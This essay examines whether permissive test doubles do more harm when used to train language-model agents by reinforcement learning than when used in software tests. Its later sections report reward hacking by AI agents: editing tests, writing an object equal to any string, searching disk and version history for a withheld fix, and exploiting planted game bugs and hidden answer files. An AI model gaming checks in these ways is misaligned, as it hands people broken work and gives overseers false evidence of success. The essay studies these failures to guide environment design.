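# Why a permissive test double does more harm in training than in testing

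## What is a test double, and when is it permissive?

A test double is software that stands in for a real component while engineers test the code that depends on it. For example, an online shop's website calls a payment company's service to charge a card. In testing, the same website code calls a double, which returns a plausible reply without charging anyone. AI developers also use doubles to train language-model agents. An agent learning to handle bookings or complaints will make many mistakes, and few companies want those mistakes in their live accounts, so the agent practises on simulated services. Every double simplifies the real service, often by accepting requests that the real service would reject. A double that does this is permissive. Testers have used permissive doubles for decades, and the question is whether the same flaw does more harm when an agent learns from the double's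 replies.

### Origin, kinds and uses

The software consultant Gerard Meszaros proposed "test double" as a generic term for dummies, stubs and mock objects in *A Pattern Language for Automated Testing of Indirect Inputs and Outputs* (2004). He took it from the stunt double in films, who has to fall from a great height but may not be able to act. In 2004, "dummy" meant roughly what he later called a fake. Meszaros set out the kinds of test double that programmers still distinguish in *Test Double Patterns* (2007), a chapter of his book on test automation.

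They are easier to compare with a made-up example. An online shop has a refund service that rejects a refund if the order has not yet reached the customer or if the amount is more than the customer paid. A support program calls the service with an order number and an amount.

| Kind | What it does | A version for the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fills a place in a function's list of parameters; nothing ever calls it | An empty object, for a test in which no refund occurs |
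| Stub | Returns replies that the test's author fixed beforehand | Always "ok", or always "amount too large" |
| Spy | Works as a stub and also records the calls it receives | "ok", plus a list of the refunds that the program requested |
| Mock | Compares each call with the calls that the author expects | Fails the test unless the program requests 40 euros for order 17 |
| Fake | Works properly, but in a much simpler way than the original | A small in-memory table of orders and refunds |

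Zhu, Terragni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests*, note that one double often plays several of these roles at once. They use "spy" for an object that wraps the real component and passes calls on to it, which Meszaros's definition doesn't require. Meszaros also divided stubs into two kinds. A "responder", such as a refund stub that only ever returns "ok", supplies valid replies so that the program can proceed normally. A "saboteur" supplies errors or exceptions so that the tester can see how the program handles them.

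Engineers have good reasons to use test doubles. The real component may not exist yet, it may be slow, calling it may have effects that nobody wants from a test, or it may be impossible to make it fail on demand. Meszaros describes a project in which his team replaced a database with in-memory tables and the tests ran 50 times faster. *Test Doubles*, Trenk and Bly's chapter on testing practice at Google, adds that tests that contact an outside server are unreliable because they can fail from a network fault unrelated to the code.

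None of these reasons requires an exact copy. Meszaros states that a double need only offer the same interface as the original, and that its author may leave out whatever a given test does not use. Trenk and Bly call the closeness of the match "fidelity" and consider perfect fidelity often infeasible and often unnecessary. Some gap between the double and the service is therefore part of the design, and permissiveness is one particular kind of gap.

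### A definition of permissiveness

Give the real service and its double the same starting data and the same sequence of earlier calls, and call the resulting state $s$. Let $R(s)$ be the set of calls that the real service would accept next, and $D(s)$ the set that the double would accept, where accepting a call means reporting success. The double is permissive if, in at least one state,

$$D(s) \setminus R(s) \neq \varnothing,$$

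that is, if the double accepts some call that the real service rejects.

The refund double in the running example returns "ok" to every well-formed call, meaning any call that contains an order number and a numerical amount. Suppose a customer has paid 50 euros and the parcel is still in the van. The real service would reject any refund for that order, but the double accepts them all. After delivery, they differ only on refunds above 50 euros. One state with such a gap is enough to make a double permissive, so the definition is easy to meet. How much the gap matters depends on how often a program or an agent reaches that state.

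A double has the opposite fault, excessive strictness, when it rejects a call that the real service accepts, so that $R(s) \setminus D(s)$ is not empty. A double can have both faults, for instance if it pays out on undelivered orders but rejects amounts with cents. Meszaros uses "strict" and "lenient" differently, to describe whether a mock tolerates calls in an unexpected order. A mock can reject many calls and still be permissive, because its rejections follow the expectations of the test's author, who may not have had the service's rules in mind. Test authors also state few expectations. In the 11 Java projects that Zhu and colleagues examined, 41 per cent of the test cases with doubles contained at least one check on the calls, but those checks covered only 9 per cent of the calls.

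A silent no-op reports success but changes nothing. Trenk and Bly imagine a database double that ignores whatever a program writes to it and always returns empty results. When this double accepts a valid record, it is not being permissive, because a real database would accept the record too. The fault appears later, when the program tries to read the record and gets nothing back. Over several calls, though, a no-op tends to become permissive. A refund double that keeps no record of the first refund has no basis for rejecting a second one on the same order. The definition therefore compares a double with the real system after the same history of calls, not one call at a time.

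The payments company Stripe publishes a mock server, stripe-mock, that fits this profile almost exactly. It checks the names and types of a request's parameters, returns canned replies and stores nothing. According to Stripe's documentation page *Create a refund*, the live service raises an error if the charge has already been fully refunded or if the requested refund exceeds the amount left. stripe-mock cannot apply either rule because it keeps no record of earlier charges or refunds. Stripe acknowledges that a developer who tries to test a particular error will get a success response from stripe-mock instead. It recommends the tool only for basic sanity checks, such as whether client code contacts the right address with the right parameters, and tells developers to test any change to their integration in Stripe's separate test mode.

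Used that way, stripe-mock is good engineering. So is an even cruder double in Trenk and Bly's chapter, which stands in for a credit card service and returns "true" for any card and amount. They use it to test that the shop's code rejects expired cards. The test is sound because the shop's code checks the expiry date before it contacts the card service, so the double's response doesn't affect the result. A permissive double misleads only when the result depends on a call that it wrongly accepts.

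### A case from AI research

Researchers who measure how well language models use software tools face the same problem as software testers on a larger scale, because they depend on thousands of outside services that change or disappear. The benchmark *StableToolBench* (2024) handles this with a virtual server, which first looks for a stored reply to the same call with the same arguments. If there is none, the server tries the real service, and if that is unavailable, a simulator produces a reply. The server then stores the reply for reuse.

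Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Gecko* that this benchmark does not validate arguments and generates responses for all calls, including invalid ones that a real server would reject. If they are right, the simulator is a permissive double in the sense above. The store would make the problem a little worse, because a wrongly accepted call would receive the same success each time it was repeated.

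Zhang and colleagues' remark needs some discounting because it comes from a passage on the advantages of Gecko, a competing simulator, and they don't report how often the benchmark's simulator accepts a bad call. The remark also fits the simulator better than the whole server, because a live service can still reject an invalid call that reaches it. It doesn't establish how the benchmark's later simulator behaves, which the developers fine-tuned on about 110,000 samples of recorded API data (*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, 2025).

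Gecko does have a validator, but it misses some invalid calls. Fixed rules catch calls with missing arguments or the wrong data type, and in the developers' test they caught all of them. Other constraints appear only in a tool's written description, for example that a stock-price tool expects the ticker AAPL and not "Apple Inc.". Gecko uses a language model to check these, and it caught between 63 and 71 per cent of the errors, depending on the model. When the language model misses an error and the real tool would have refused the call, Gecko is permissive too. The rules that are easy to check are those in a service's formal specification, and the refund service's rules about delivery and payment would not be there.

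### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible continuation. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the customer's complaint through every tool call to the closing message. A checker, which may be a short program or another language model, then gives the rollout a reward, often just 1 or 0. Training adjusts the policy to make actions from well-rewarded rollouts more probable. The tasks, tools and checker make up the training environment, where a test double replaces a real tool.

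A popular family of methods judges rollouts by comparison within a group. The best known is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy attempts the same task $G$ times, the checker gives the attempts rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each attempt receives a score, its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

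Suppose that two of eight attempts at a refund task earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the advantage is roughly +1.7 for each rewarded attempt and −0.6 for each of the others. Training then makes the choices in the rewarded attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round. The formula doesn't account for how an attempt earned its reward, so one that beat the average because the double accepted an impossible refund is reinforced as much as one that earned the same reward by completing the task correctly.

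### Two routes to a misled agent

A permissive double can lead the checker to reward a wrong action. For example, a customer complains that a parcel is late, and the agent issues a full refund while the parcel is still in transit. The call would fail against the real service, but the double returns "ok" and records the refund. If the checker tests for an "ok" in the transcript or a refund in the double's records, the rollout is rewarded.

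This can only happen if the checker relies on what the double returns or stores, as many checkers do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Gecko could supply rewards for reinforcement learning this way, with a language model comparing a checklist for the task with the task state that Gecko has estimated from its own simulated replies. As a rough indication of the risk, the judging model in their measurements passed 12.5 per cent of the attempts that a benchmark's official evaluator had marked as failures. The figure was the same with real tools, so the simulation added no wrong acceptances there, but the attempts came from a stock model, GPT-4o, rather than a policy trained against Gecko.

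Other checkers don't rely on the double to reject a bad call. τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines, annotates each task with the correct final state of the database, and an attempt succeeds only if the database ends up matching it. A refund on an undelivered order would leave an entry that the annotation lacks, so the attempt would fail even if the double accepted the call, provided the annotator knew the delivery rule.

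Even with a correct checker, the agent never sees the error message that the real service would have sent. Suppose the customer is entitled to 50 euros and the agent requests 60. The real service would reject the call with a reason, and the agent could read it, look up the order and try again with the right amount. The permissive double returns "ok". The checker may well notice the wrong sum and withhold the reward, but the agent gets no practice in recovering from a refusal. Gecko gives a first hint of how much such messages help, although its experiment involved no training. When Zhang and colleagues switched off argument validation, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of multi-step tasks fell from 72.0 to 70.5 per cent. The loss is small, but GPT-4o had presumably seen plenty of error messages before.

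The claim under examination draws on both routes. Its strong form is that a permissive double in a test suite can at worst hide a defect already in the code, whereas the same double in a training environment produces the defect. During reinforcement learning, the agent will find the calls that the double wrongly accepts, and training will reinforce them. Because the agent never meets the refusals that would have corrected it, it will learn a shortcut that it would not otherwise have learned and that fails against the real service.

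## How much harm does a permissive double do in a test suite?

Suppose the online shop's support program refunds the delivery charge even when a voucher has paid for it, and so requests a larger refund than the customer paid. This happens in 1 per cent of its refund requests. The real service would reject all of these requests, but the double returns "ok", so the test passes and the shop releases the program.

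### From the test to the live shop

The released program makes forbidden requests 1 per cent of the time, as it did before the test. The double did not cause the programmer to write the faulty line, and running the test, even a thousand times, changes neither that line nor the orders that customers place.

With the permissive double, the test cannot catch a forbidden request, so it loses a chance to find the defect. With a faithful double and $n$ randomly chosen orders, it would catch at least one forbidden request with probability $1-(1-0.01)^n$, which is 18 per cent for 20 orders, 63 per cent for 100 and 95 per cent for 300.

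Programmers rarely test on random orders, though. They write a few cases by hand. Graves's *Larger Testing*, another chapter on testing practice at Google, points out that such data covers a narrow range and tends to share its author's biases. A programmer who forgot about vouchers when writing the code will probably forget about them when writing the test. Then even a perfect double would not have exposed the defect, so the permissive one did no harm.

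The expected number of bad requests that one can blame on the double is therefore

$$H = d \, p \, N,$$

where $p$ is the defect rate, $d$ is the probability that the same test with a faithful double would have exposed the defect, and $N$ is the number of requests that the live program makes before somebody finds the problem another way. With $p = 0.01$, $d = 0.5$ and $N = 2{,}500$, the double is responsible for 12 or 13 bad requests. The program's code fixes $p$, the programmer's choice of test cases limits $d$, and later checks limit $N$.

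Those later checks include integration tests, which run the program together with the real service or a close copy of it. A cautious shop also releases a new version to a small share of customers first and watches the error logs. The real service rejects the bad requests, and a hundred rejected refunds in a log are easier to spot than a hundred slightly wrong amounts that went through. If the program ignores the rejection and tells customers their money is on its way, the shop will learn of the defect from complaints.

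None of this guarantees a small $N$. Graves warns that larger tests often have no clear owner and are slower and less reliable than unit tests, which check one small piece of code. Tests in the live environment also run too late to block the release of the code they test. Limiting the number of bad requests also doesn't limit the harm each one can do.

### Shared fakes and drift

The calculation so far covers one program, in which the fake hides one bug. A fake that many teams share can hide a bug in each team's program. Suppose 40 programs call the refund service and all of them use the same fake in their tests. If the fake doesn't compare the refund with the payment, any of the 40 teams can release a program that requests too large a refund, and its tests won't reveal the bug. If the figures above apply to each program, the total is about 500 bad requests.

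That total is a plain sum, $\sum_i d_i p_i N_i$. A forty-first program adds its own term and leaves the other 40 unchanged, because one team's faulty requests don't make another team's program worse. Sharing the fake also makes the repair easier, because once somebody adds the missing rule, every team's tests that trigger it will fail on the next run.

Harm can also add up within one system that replaces several services with doubles. In Graves's example, two doubles are each only 10 per cent accurate, so a bug is 99 per cent likely when the real parts come together. If each of $N$ doubles is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For six doubles and an $\varepsilon$ of 5 per cent, that is about 26 per cent. This chance never exceeds $N\varepsilon$, so it grows at most in proportion to the number of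 doubles, not exponentially as Graves says.

A double can also become permissive without anyone changing it. Say the refund service introduces a 90-day limit in March. From that day the fake accepts refunds that the service rejects, and programs that were correct in February now have a defect that their tests can't detect. Graves explains that nobody notices the test needs updating because the engineer who writes a mock usually didn't write the service behind it, and the service's owners may never see the test. This drift can go on for years, but the service's new rule causes the defects, and a program with no tests would break on the same day.

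Some publicly available fakes have gaps from the start. One such fake is moto, which emulates Amazon's cloud services. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026), which used moto for performance measurements, notes that it doesn't model throttling, the refusal of calls that arrive too fast. The same gap affects other teams that rely on moto to test how their code handles those refusals. The paper allows for the gap by comparing two versions of the platform on the same emulation and making no claim about absolute speed on Amazon's servers.

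In a test suite, the harm doesn't reinforce itself, because the program that receives the "ok" stays the same until a person edits it. People could still spread the defect by reading the fake to find out what the service allows, or by copying a faulty function from a colleague whose tests pass. But it would spread only as fast as people write code, and they have other sources of information about the service.

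### Google's years of heavy mocking

Trenk and Bly recount that Google's engineers wrote a great many tests with mocking frameworks over several years before recognising that the tests needed constant maintenance and rarely found bugs. These frameworks, libraries that create a double in a line or two of code, had at first seemed to suit every problem, because they let engineers test a piece of code without working out how to construct everything it depended on.

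Tests full of stubs caused trouble partly because they describe how the code works inside, so a harmless rewrite can break them. Some engineers at Google jokingly call tests that overuse checks on calls "change-detector tests". The tests also duplicated the behaviour of the real components in many places, and the copies stopped matching the originals. Many engineers there now avoid mocking frameworks. Trenk and Bly recommend the real component if it is fast, predictable and simple to set up, and otherwise a fake that the service's own team maintains. They give no figures, and they admit that practice still varies widely between teams. They stress the engineers' time that was lost, and don't estimate how many defects reached users.

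In an older case, defects did get past the doubles. *tl;dw* (Batchelder, 2012) summarises a conference talk by Augie Fackler and Nathaniel Manista, who worked on Google Code, Google's hosting service for software projects. In 2009 their team began to require tests for all new and modified code, and everyone wrote their own mocks. Whenever the real code changed, someone had to find and update every mock of it. The mocks diverged from the code, the tests passed, and the product then broke on deployment. The team eventually moved to a single collection of shared fakes, used only for expensive external services.

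This is a summary of a recollection, again without counts, but it fits quite well with the view that the harm is bounded. The double hid a defect, the release exposed it, and the engineers repaired it. They also chose to share their fakes, despite the risk that every test using the same fake could miss the same defect, because one fake is easier to keep correct than many mocks.

### What researchers have counted

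Doubles are common enough for a small flaw in them to matter. *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Mocking Frameworks in Apache* found that 66 per cent of the Java projects at Apache, a large family of open-source software, use a mocking framework. Within a project, programmers use doubles selectively. *To Mock or Not To Mock?* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2017) examined 4,419 test classes from three open-source systems and one commercial one and found mocks in a quarter of them. In a sample of 2,178 dependencies sorted by hand, programmers had mocked around 70 per cent of the databases, web services and other external dependencies, but only 36 per cent of the classes that hold the system's own business rules.

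Doubles are thus most common where a programmer is least likely to know all the rules. In interviews and a survey of 105 programmers, Spadini and colleagues found that keeping a mock compatible with the original was among the main difficulties developers reported. The developers they interviewed also said they use the real component when a test is meant to check the connection to it.

Programmers mostly write doubles that succeed. In *Use of Test Doubles in Android Testing*, Fazzini, Choi and colleagues (2022) started from 1,006 Android apps and studied 2,365 doubles in the ten that used doubles the most. Of the 2,174 replies that programmers fixed in advance, 2,102 were ordinary values and 72 were exceptions, which Java code usually uses to signal failure. The share of failures is probably higher than 3 per cent, because an ordinary value such as "false" can also mean a refusal.

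Fazzini and colleagues also come closest to documenting defects that doubles could hide. They found 19 mismatched stubs in four of the ten apps. In the flashcard app AnkiDroid, a stub returned a different value from the one the test's author expected, so the program took another path and skipped the lines the test was meant to check, but the test passed. Nineteen is small beside 2,174 fixed replies, but it covers only stubs that failed to do what their authors intended. A permissive stub may do exactly what its author intended and still differ from the real service.

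Coding agents, language models that write and edit software largely on their own, may be making doubles more common. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analysed 1.2 million changes that developers and agents made to 2,168 code repositories in 2025. Of the changes that touched tests, 36 per cent of those by agents added doubles, compared with 26 per cent of the rest.

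For *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed the doubles from 165 test suites and had language models and coding agents write replacements. The agents' Java tests ran successfully more often than those of the models alone, but their doubles matched the behaviour of the originals no better, and tests could pass despite the differences. Developers wrote the originals, so a replacement with a perfect score would reproduce any permissiveness in them.

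No published study appears to count the defects that reached users because a double accepted too much. In a related study, Zhu and colleagues injected artificial faults into Java programs. The 240 tests they selected, all of which used doubles, ran code containing 8,579 of these faults and detected 58 per cent. The study doesn't show how many of the other 42 per cent were missed because of the doubles, since ordinary tests miss faults too and the researchers didn't repeat the tests with real components. In practice, according to Graves, changes to configuration files are the leading cause of major outages at Google, and unit tests would miss these problems even with perfect doubles. But Google has many checks after unit testing, and a small company with few of them might have a different record.

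### What doubles catch

Zhu and colleagues found that checks on the calls to doubles detected 1,557 injected faults, 782 of which were missed by ordinary checks on results. Many of those 782 involved actions that don't show up in a program's return value, such as sending the wrong error message to a customer's browser. A refund request is also an action of this kind. One developer told Spadini and colleagues that they couldn't remember ever finding a bug with mocks. The injected faults suggest that this experience isn't universal, although they may not resemble real faults.

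Speed and reliability also affect how many defects a team catches with its tests. Another interviewed developer had database integration tests that took 40 minutes, which is too long to wait after every small edit. Trenk and Bly consider an extra second per test reasonable for five tests but not for 500. They also warn that when tests fail at random, developers may stop trusting them and ignore the failures. Developers who ignore a test against the real service lose the benefit of its higher fidelity.

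Finally, doubles can produce failures that are rare in a real service. Ning and colleagues give the example of a payment program that may ask a bank up to three times to authorise a charge and should retry only after a timeout. Their stub times out on the first call and approves the next ones, which a programmer can't ask a real bank to do. A correct program stops after the second call, but a faulty version requests a third authorisation for a charge that has already been approved. Both versions report success, so checking the result doesn't reveal the fault, but counting the calls does.

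## What happens when code is selected for passing the tests?

The estimate of 12 or 13 bad refund requests was based on a defect rate fixed before any test ran. But sometimes a person or tool produces one version of the code after another and keeps the first that passes the suite. The tests then affect which code is kept, so a flaw in them can raise the defect rate. This is the best objection to a sharp line between testing and training, because it happens in ordinary software development.

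### Repair by trial and error

Automated program repair is the clearest example of selecting code for passing tests. One repair tool, GenProg, takes a C program with a bug and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. It deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the program, runs the tests on each altered version, and recombines the versions that do best until one passes every test. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in open-source programs.

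In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the published patches of GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE.

| Tool | Patches examined | Right output in every test | Correct | Passing patches that amount to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 of 44 |
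| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

GenProg's five correct patches repaired 2 of the 105 bugs. That figure slightly understates the tool's performance, since 36 of the "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program does. The last column also counts patches that insert a single "return" or "exit", which makes the program skip the code that follows.

Most of GenProg's patches didn't produce the right output in the tests they had passed. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only whether the program had ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success. A patch could produce the wrong image and still pass, much as a forbidden refund passes when a test double returns "ok". For the programming language PHP, the patched version also ran the script that judged the patch, and GenProg's software counted some crashes of that script as passes.

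The other wrong patches gave the right output in every test, but the tests covered too little. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature removed the failure. In libtiff, the patches deleted a faulty check against integer overflow, which reopened a known security hole that could let an attacker run their own code. Other patches left a program unable to do standard tasks such as decompressing non-zero files.

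To see how much deletion alone could achieve, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove code or force a branch one way. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. Nobody had designed GenProg to remove features, but among the changes it could make, more passed the tests by removing a feature than by repairing it.

### What the search adds

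Suppose that each random edit has a probability $c$ of being correct and a probability $w$ of being wrong but passing. The tool stops at the first edit that passes, or gives up after $n$ independent tries. It then delivers a wrong patch with probability

$$\frac{w}{c+w}\left[1-(1-c-w)^n\right].$$

Suppose each try has a 0.1 per cent chance ($c$) of producing a correct patch and a 1 per cent chance ($w$) of producing a wrong patch that passes the tests. If the first passing patch is kept, the chance of keeping a wrong one is 1 per cent with a single try, about 61 per cent with up to 100 tries, and about 91 per cent with up to 500, although the tests are no worse. The number of tries, $n$, is one measure of selection pressure, the degree to which a process keeps whatever scores well and discards the rest. When tests check a program that somebody has already written, there is no number of tries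 to increase.

The harm from a long search depends on the share of passing edits that are wrong. For GenProg's published patches, that share was 105 of 110, or 95 per cent. If a tool found correct solutions more easily than wrong ones, the share would be small and a long search would do little harm.

Better tests reduce $w$ but don't increase $c$. When Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again, it produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely build a correct patch. The search space of a later tool, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of these were in GenProg's search space.

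### Overfitting, by tools and by students

In machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on the examples used to train it and worse on new ones. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the same effect in program repair. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor had written one from the assignment's requirements, and a tool had generated most of the other from a model solution. GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) each attempted 62,240 repairs using tests from the instructor's suite. The median patch passed all the tests used to select it but only 75 per cent of the held-out ones.

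One student's program was supposed to return the median of three numbers. In a run that used the generated suite as the target, GenProg produced a version that usually returns the third number when the second is smaller than the first. The suite had only one such case, 2, 0 and 1, where the third number is the median. Given 6, 2 and 8, the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. The student's original program failed one of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched program failed two.

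Suites with higher coverage led to better patches, so the extent of overfitting depends on the tests. Lo, Le Goues and their co-authors also found overfitting in tools that construct patches by logical analysis of the program, so it isn't limited to GenProg's kind of search. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting is unavoidable in principle when tests are the only guide, because a suite specifies only part of what a program should do. This argument doesn't establish how often a particular tool will overfit with a particular suite.

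People also write code to pass tests. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test and then writes code until it passes. If the test uses a refund stub that always returns "ok", the programmer is fitting the code to a permissive double. This is a mild form of selection because the programmer also knows what a refund is for and wouldn't pass the test by deleting the refund feature. Qi and colleagues likewise argue that a suite with thin coverage may be good enough for developers, who understand the application and want a correct patch, but not for a tool that has only the suite to go by.

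Smith and colleagues' study of students is a reason not to rely too much on programmers knowing a program's purpose. The students had clear written requirements and could see how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but not the tests themselves. Their fixes still overfit, and the study found no significant difference between the students' fixes and the tools'. The students were beginners, and their grades were proportional to the number of tests passed. Knowing a program's purpose probably helps less when people are paid or graded by how many tests they pass.

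### Agents that revise until the tests pass

A coding agent is somewhere between GenProg and a programmer. It can read the task description, but it often works by submitting code, seeing which tests fail and trying again. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests whether agents follow the description or the tests when the two conflict. It uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in large Python projects, and 103 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. Each task has one version in which a test expects a wrong value and another in which two tests contradict each other. A correct solution fails both versions. The instructions tell agents not to modify the tests and to stop and explain if they find a flawed one, so an agent that passes has cheated.

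OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with a wrong value and 54 per cent of those with a contradiction, but only 2.9 per cent of the puzzles with a wrong value. Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 used more varied methods. In one task, a test required an error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any string. Other solutions counted the calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second.

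Four changes to the set-up altered these rates:

| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Allow several submissions, with feedback on failed tests | Up from 33 to 38 per cent, averaged over the models |
| Hide the tests from the agent | Down to nearly zero |
| Let the agent stop and call for a human | GPT-5 down from 54 to 9 per cent, OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12; much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
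| Replace loose instructions with strict ones (puzzles with a contradiction) | GPT-5 down from 92 to 1 per cent |

Feedback has a small effect, in the direction one would expect from selection. Most of the cheating doesn't need a long series of failures, because an agent that can read the tests can aim at them from the start. The agent's understanding of its goal also matters, since a change of wording had a large effect on GPT-5. When the tests were hidden, however, agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. None of these rates measures how often agents cheat in everyday work, where a correct solution usually passes.

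Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether newer models would cheat in a different way, by looking for the published fix. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. Gui had removed later versions of the code and blocked the network, so the models could not get the fix. Nearly every model still searched for it, first in the project's version history, then in the raw storage beneath that history, and finally across the disk.

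Gui found these searches mostly on the hardest problems, whereas Zhong and colleagues saw more cheating on tasks that had been easy in their original form. The two results may be compatible, because Zhong and colleagues counted successful cheats, which can require a good understanding of the code, while Gui counted attempts. Gui's broad count also includes listing the installed packages and header files, which an engineer might reasonably do when a program fails to build, and some of the tasks were about build failures. Gui attributes the searching to earlier training in environments that leaked the answer, but the experiment compared finished models and didn't vary their training.

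### When the agent also writes the doubles

The evidence so far concerns weak or contradictory tests, and none of it involves a double of an outside service accepting a forbidden call. Zhong and colleagues recount a closer case, a 1998 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to control the landing of an aircraft in a physics simulator. Such an algorithm breeds programs from the best of the previous generation. The one in this experiment found that a huge force overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and became zero, which earned a perfect score. The simulator stood in for a real aircraft and accepted a landing that no real aircraft would survive. Selection against this faulty double produced the exploit without training a neural network by reinforcement learning.

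Coding agents now write many doubles themselves. Hora and Robbes found that agents added doubles more often than other contributors, with an overall gap of ten percentage points. They also compared the two groups within the same projects. In 179 projects where agents were very active, the median share was 36 per cent for agents and 28 per cent for other contributors, which the researchers class as a small effect. In 282 projects with less agent activity, the medians were 27 and 24 per cent, a negligible effect. Part of the overall gap therefore reflects which projects use agents. The comparison group may also contain work by agents that left no trace in the project's records, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

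Agents are adding a growing share of doubles, though. They made 9 per cent of all changes that added doubles, but 19 per cent in projects created in 2025. Instructions may not fully control when agents add them. The browser-use project tells agents never to mock anything except the language model, but Hora and Robbes found five agent changes there that added mocks, two of which seemed to mock something else.

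They didn't examine whether the doubles were permissive or whether the same agent had written the code under test. When one agent writes both, the same misunderstanding can affect the code and the double. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the shop can refund a delivery charge covered by a voucher. It writes a program that requests the refund and a stub that approves it, and the test passes. A second author might have read the refund service's rules and written a stub that refuses the request.

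An agent that revises until the tests pass may also loosen the stub instead of correcting the program. If the first version of the stub rejects the refund, either change makes the test pass, and loosening the stub may take one line. Making the tests read-only doesn't help if the agent is supposed to write them, so somebody else has to supply the stub or check it against the real service.

### A patch and a policy

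Selection pressure matters more than whether people call an activity testing or training. A test suite can lead to defects if a tool searches for code that passes it. But a permissive test double in a training environment doesn't encourage bad calls if those calls never affect the reward.

But GenProg's patch to libtiff changes only that program, and a maintainer who discovers the security hole can restore the earlier version. GenProg itself is the same when it starts the next repair. A coding agent that rigs a test also begins its next task with the same policy, unless somebody trains it on the result. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, which then handles every later customer and perhaps quite different tasks. Developers can go back to an earlier copy of the model, but they then lose whatever else it learned in the meantime.

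## How does reinforcement learning find and reinforce a gap in a double?

A policy learns a shortcut only if the agent makes a call that the double wrongly accepts and the rollout containing that call earns more reward than the agent's other attempts. A training run gives the agent far more chances to make such a call than a test suite does.

### Finding the gap

Suppose that one call in 10,000 hits the gap. A test suite that makes 200 calls then hits it at least once with probability

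$$1-(1-0.0001)^{200} \approx 0.02,$$

or about 2 per cent. Now take a training run with 400 updates, each of which adjusts the policy once on the basis of 256 rollouts. If a rollout contains 10 calls, the agent makes 1,024,000 calls in total and hits the gap about 102 times. Each update has a 23 per cent chance of including a hit, so the first one comes in the fourth or fifth update on average.

The calculation assumes that each call has the same chance of hitting the gap whatever happened in the others, but real calls aren't independent. A test suite usually repeats the same 200 calls, so rerunning it adds nothing. In training, the agent attempts the same task several times, and if it refunds an undelivered parcel in one attempt, it will probably do so in another. This clustering leaves the expected number of hits at 102 but makes a run without any hits more likely. The effect is small here,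 because even if the hits came in clusters of eight, a run would have about 13 clusters, and the chance of having none would be about three in a million. A bigger problem is that the training tasks may not include any undelivered parcels, in which case even a million calls wouldn't hit the gap.

The size of the run in this example is realistic. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also used 256 rollouts per update to train language-model agents on office work, terminal commands, code repair and software feature development. Their rollouts were mostly longer than those in the example. In the first 20 updates of one run, the agent took about 7 steps per office task and 77 per feature. With equal numbers of rollouts for the four kinds of task, that makes roughly 9,300 steps per update, compared with 2,560 calls in the example. Many of the steps in *Maco-RL*, however, were terminal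 commands rather than calls to a simulated service.

The rate of one in 10,000 is a placeholder, because a language model doesn't choose its calls at random. Its training data includes a lot about shops and refunds, so it might request an early refund in one call out of 50 and never request a refund of minus 30 euros. If the data also includes the payment company's documentation, the model may predict that the live service would reject a second refund, and so never try one on the double, even though the double would accept it.

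For some gaps, the starting rate is high. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in text-based games and had 12 finished language models play them. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves disks between pegs and must never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The altered game accepts this move, which makes it a permissive double of the real game. Five games had a planted bug of this kind, although in one of them the bug leaked information instead of accepting an illegal move. The models exploited the bug in 35 per cent of their sessions on average, with a range from 8 to 50 per cent.

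These rates probably overstate how often an agent would find a gap in a refund service. The models could read the game's faulty source code, whereas an agent in training usually sees only a tool's replies. Each session also consisted of three games, and the researchers acknowledge that a weaker model may break a rule by accident.

In another of their experiments, the models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games and access to a hidden file containing the answer. Two of the five models never used the file. The other three often needed several games to find it, but after using it once, they nearly always used it again. No training took place, so the habit spread through the model's memory of its own success. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect on later rollouts, but it does this by changing the policy, so the agent doesn't need to remember anything.

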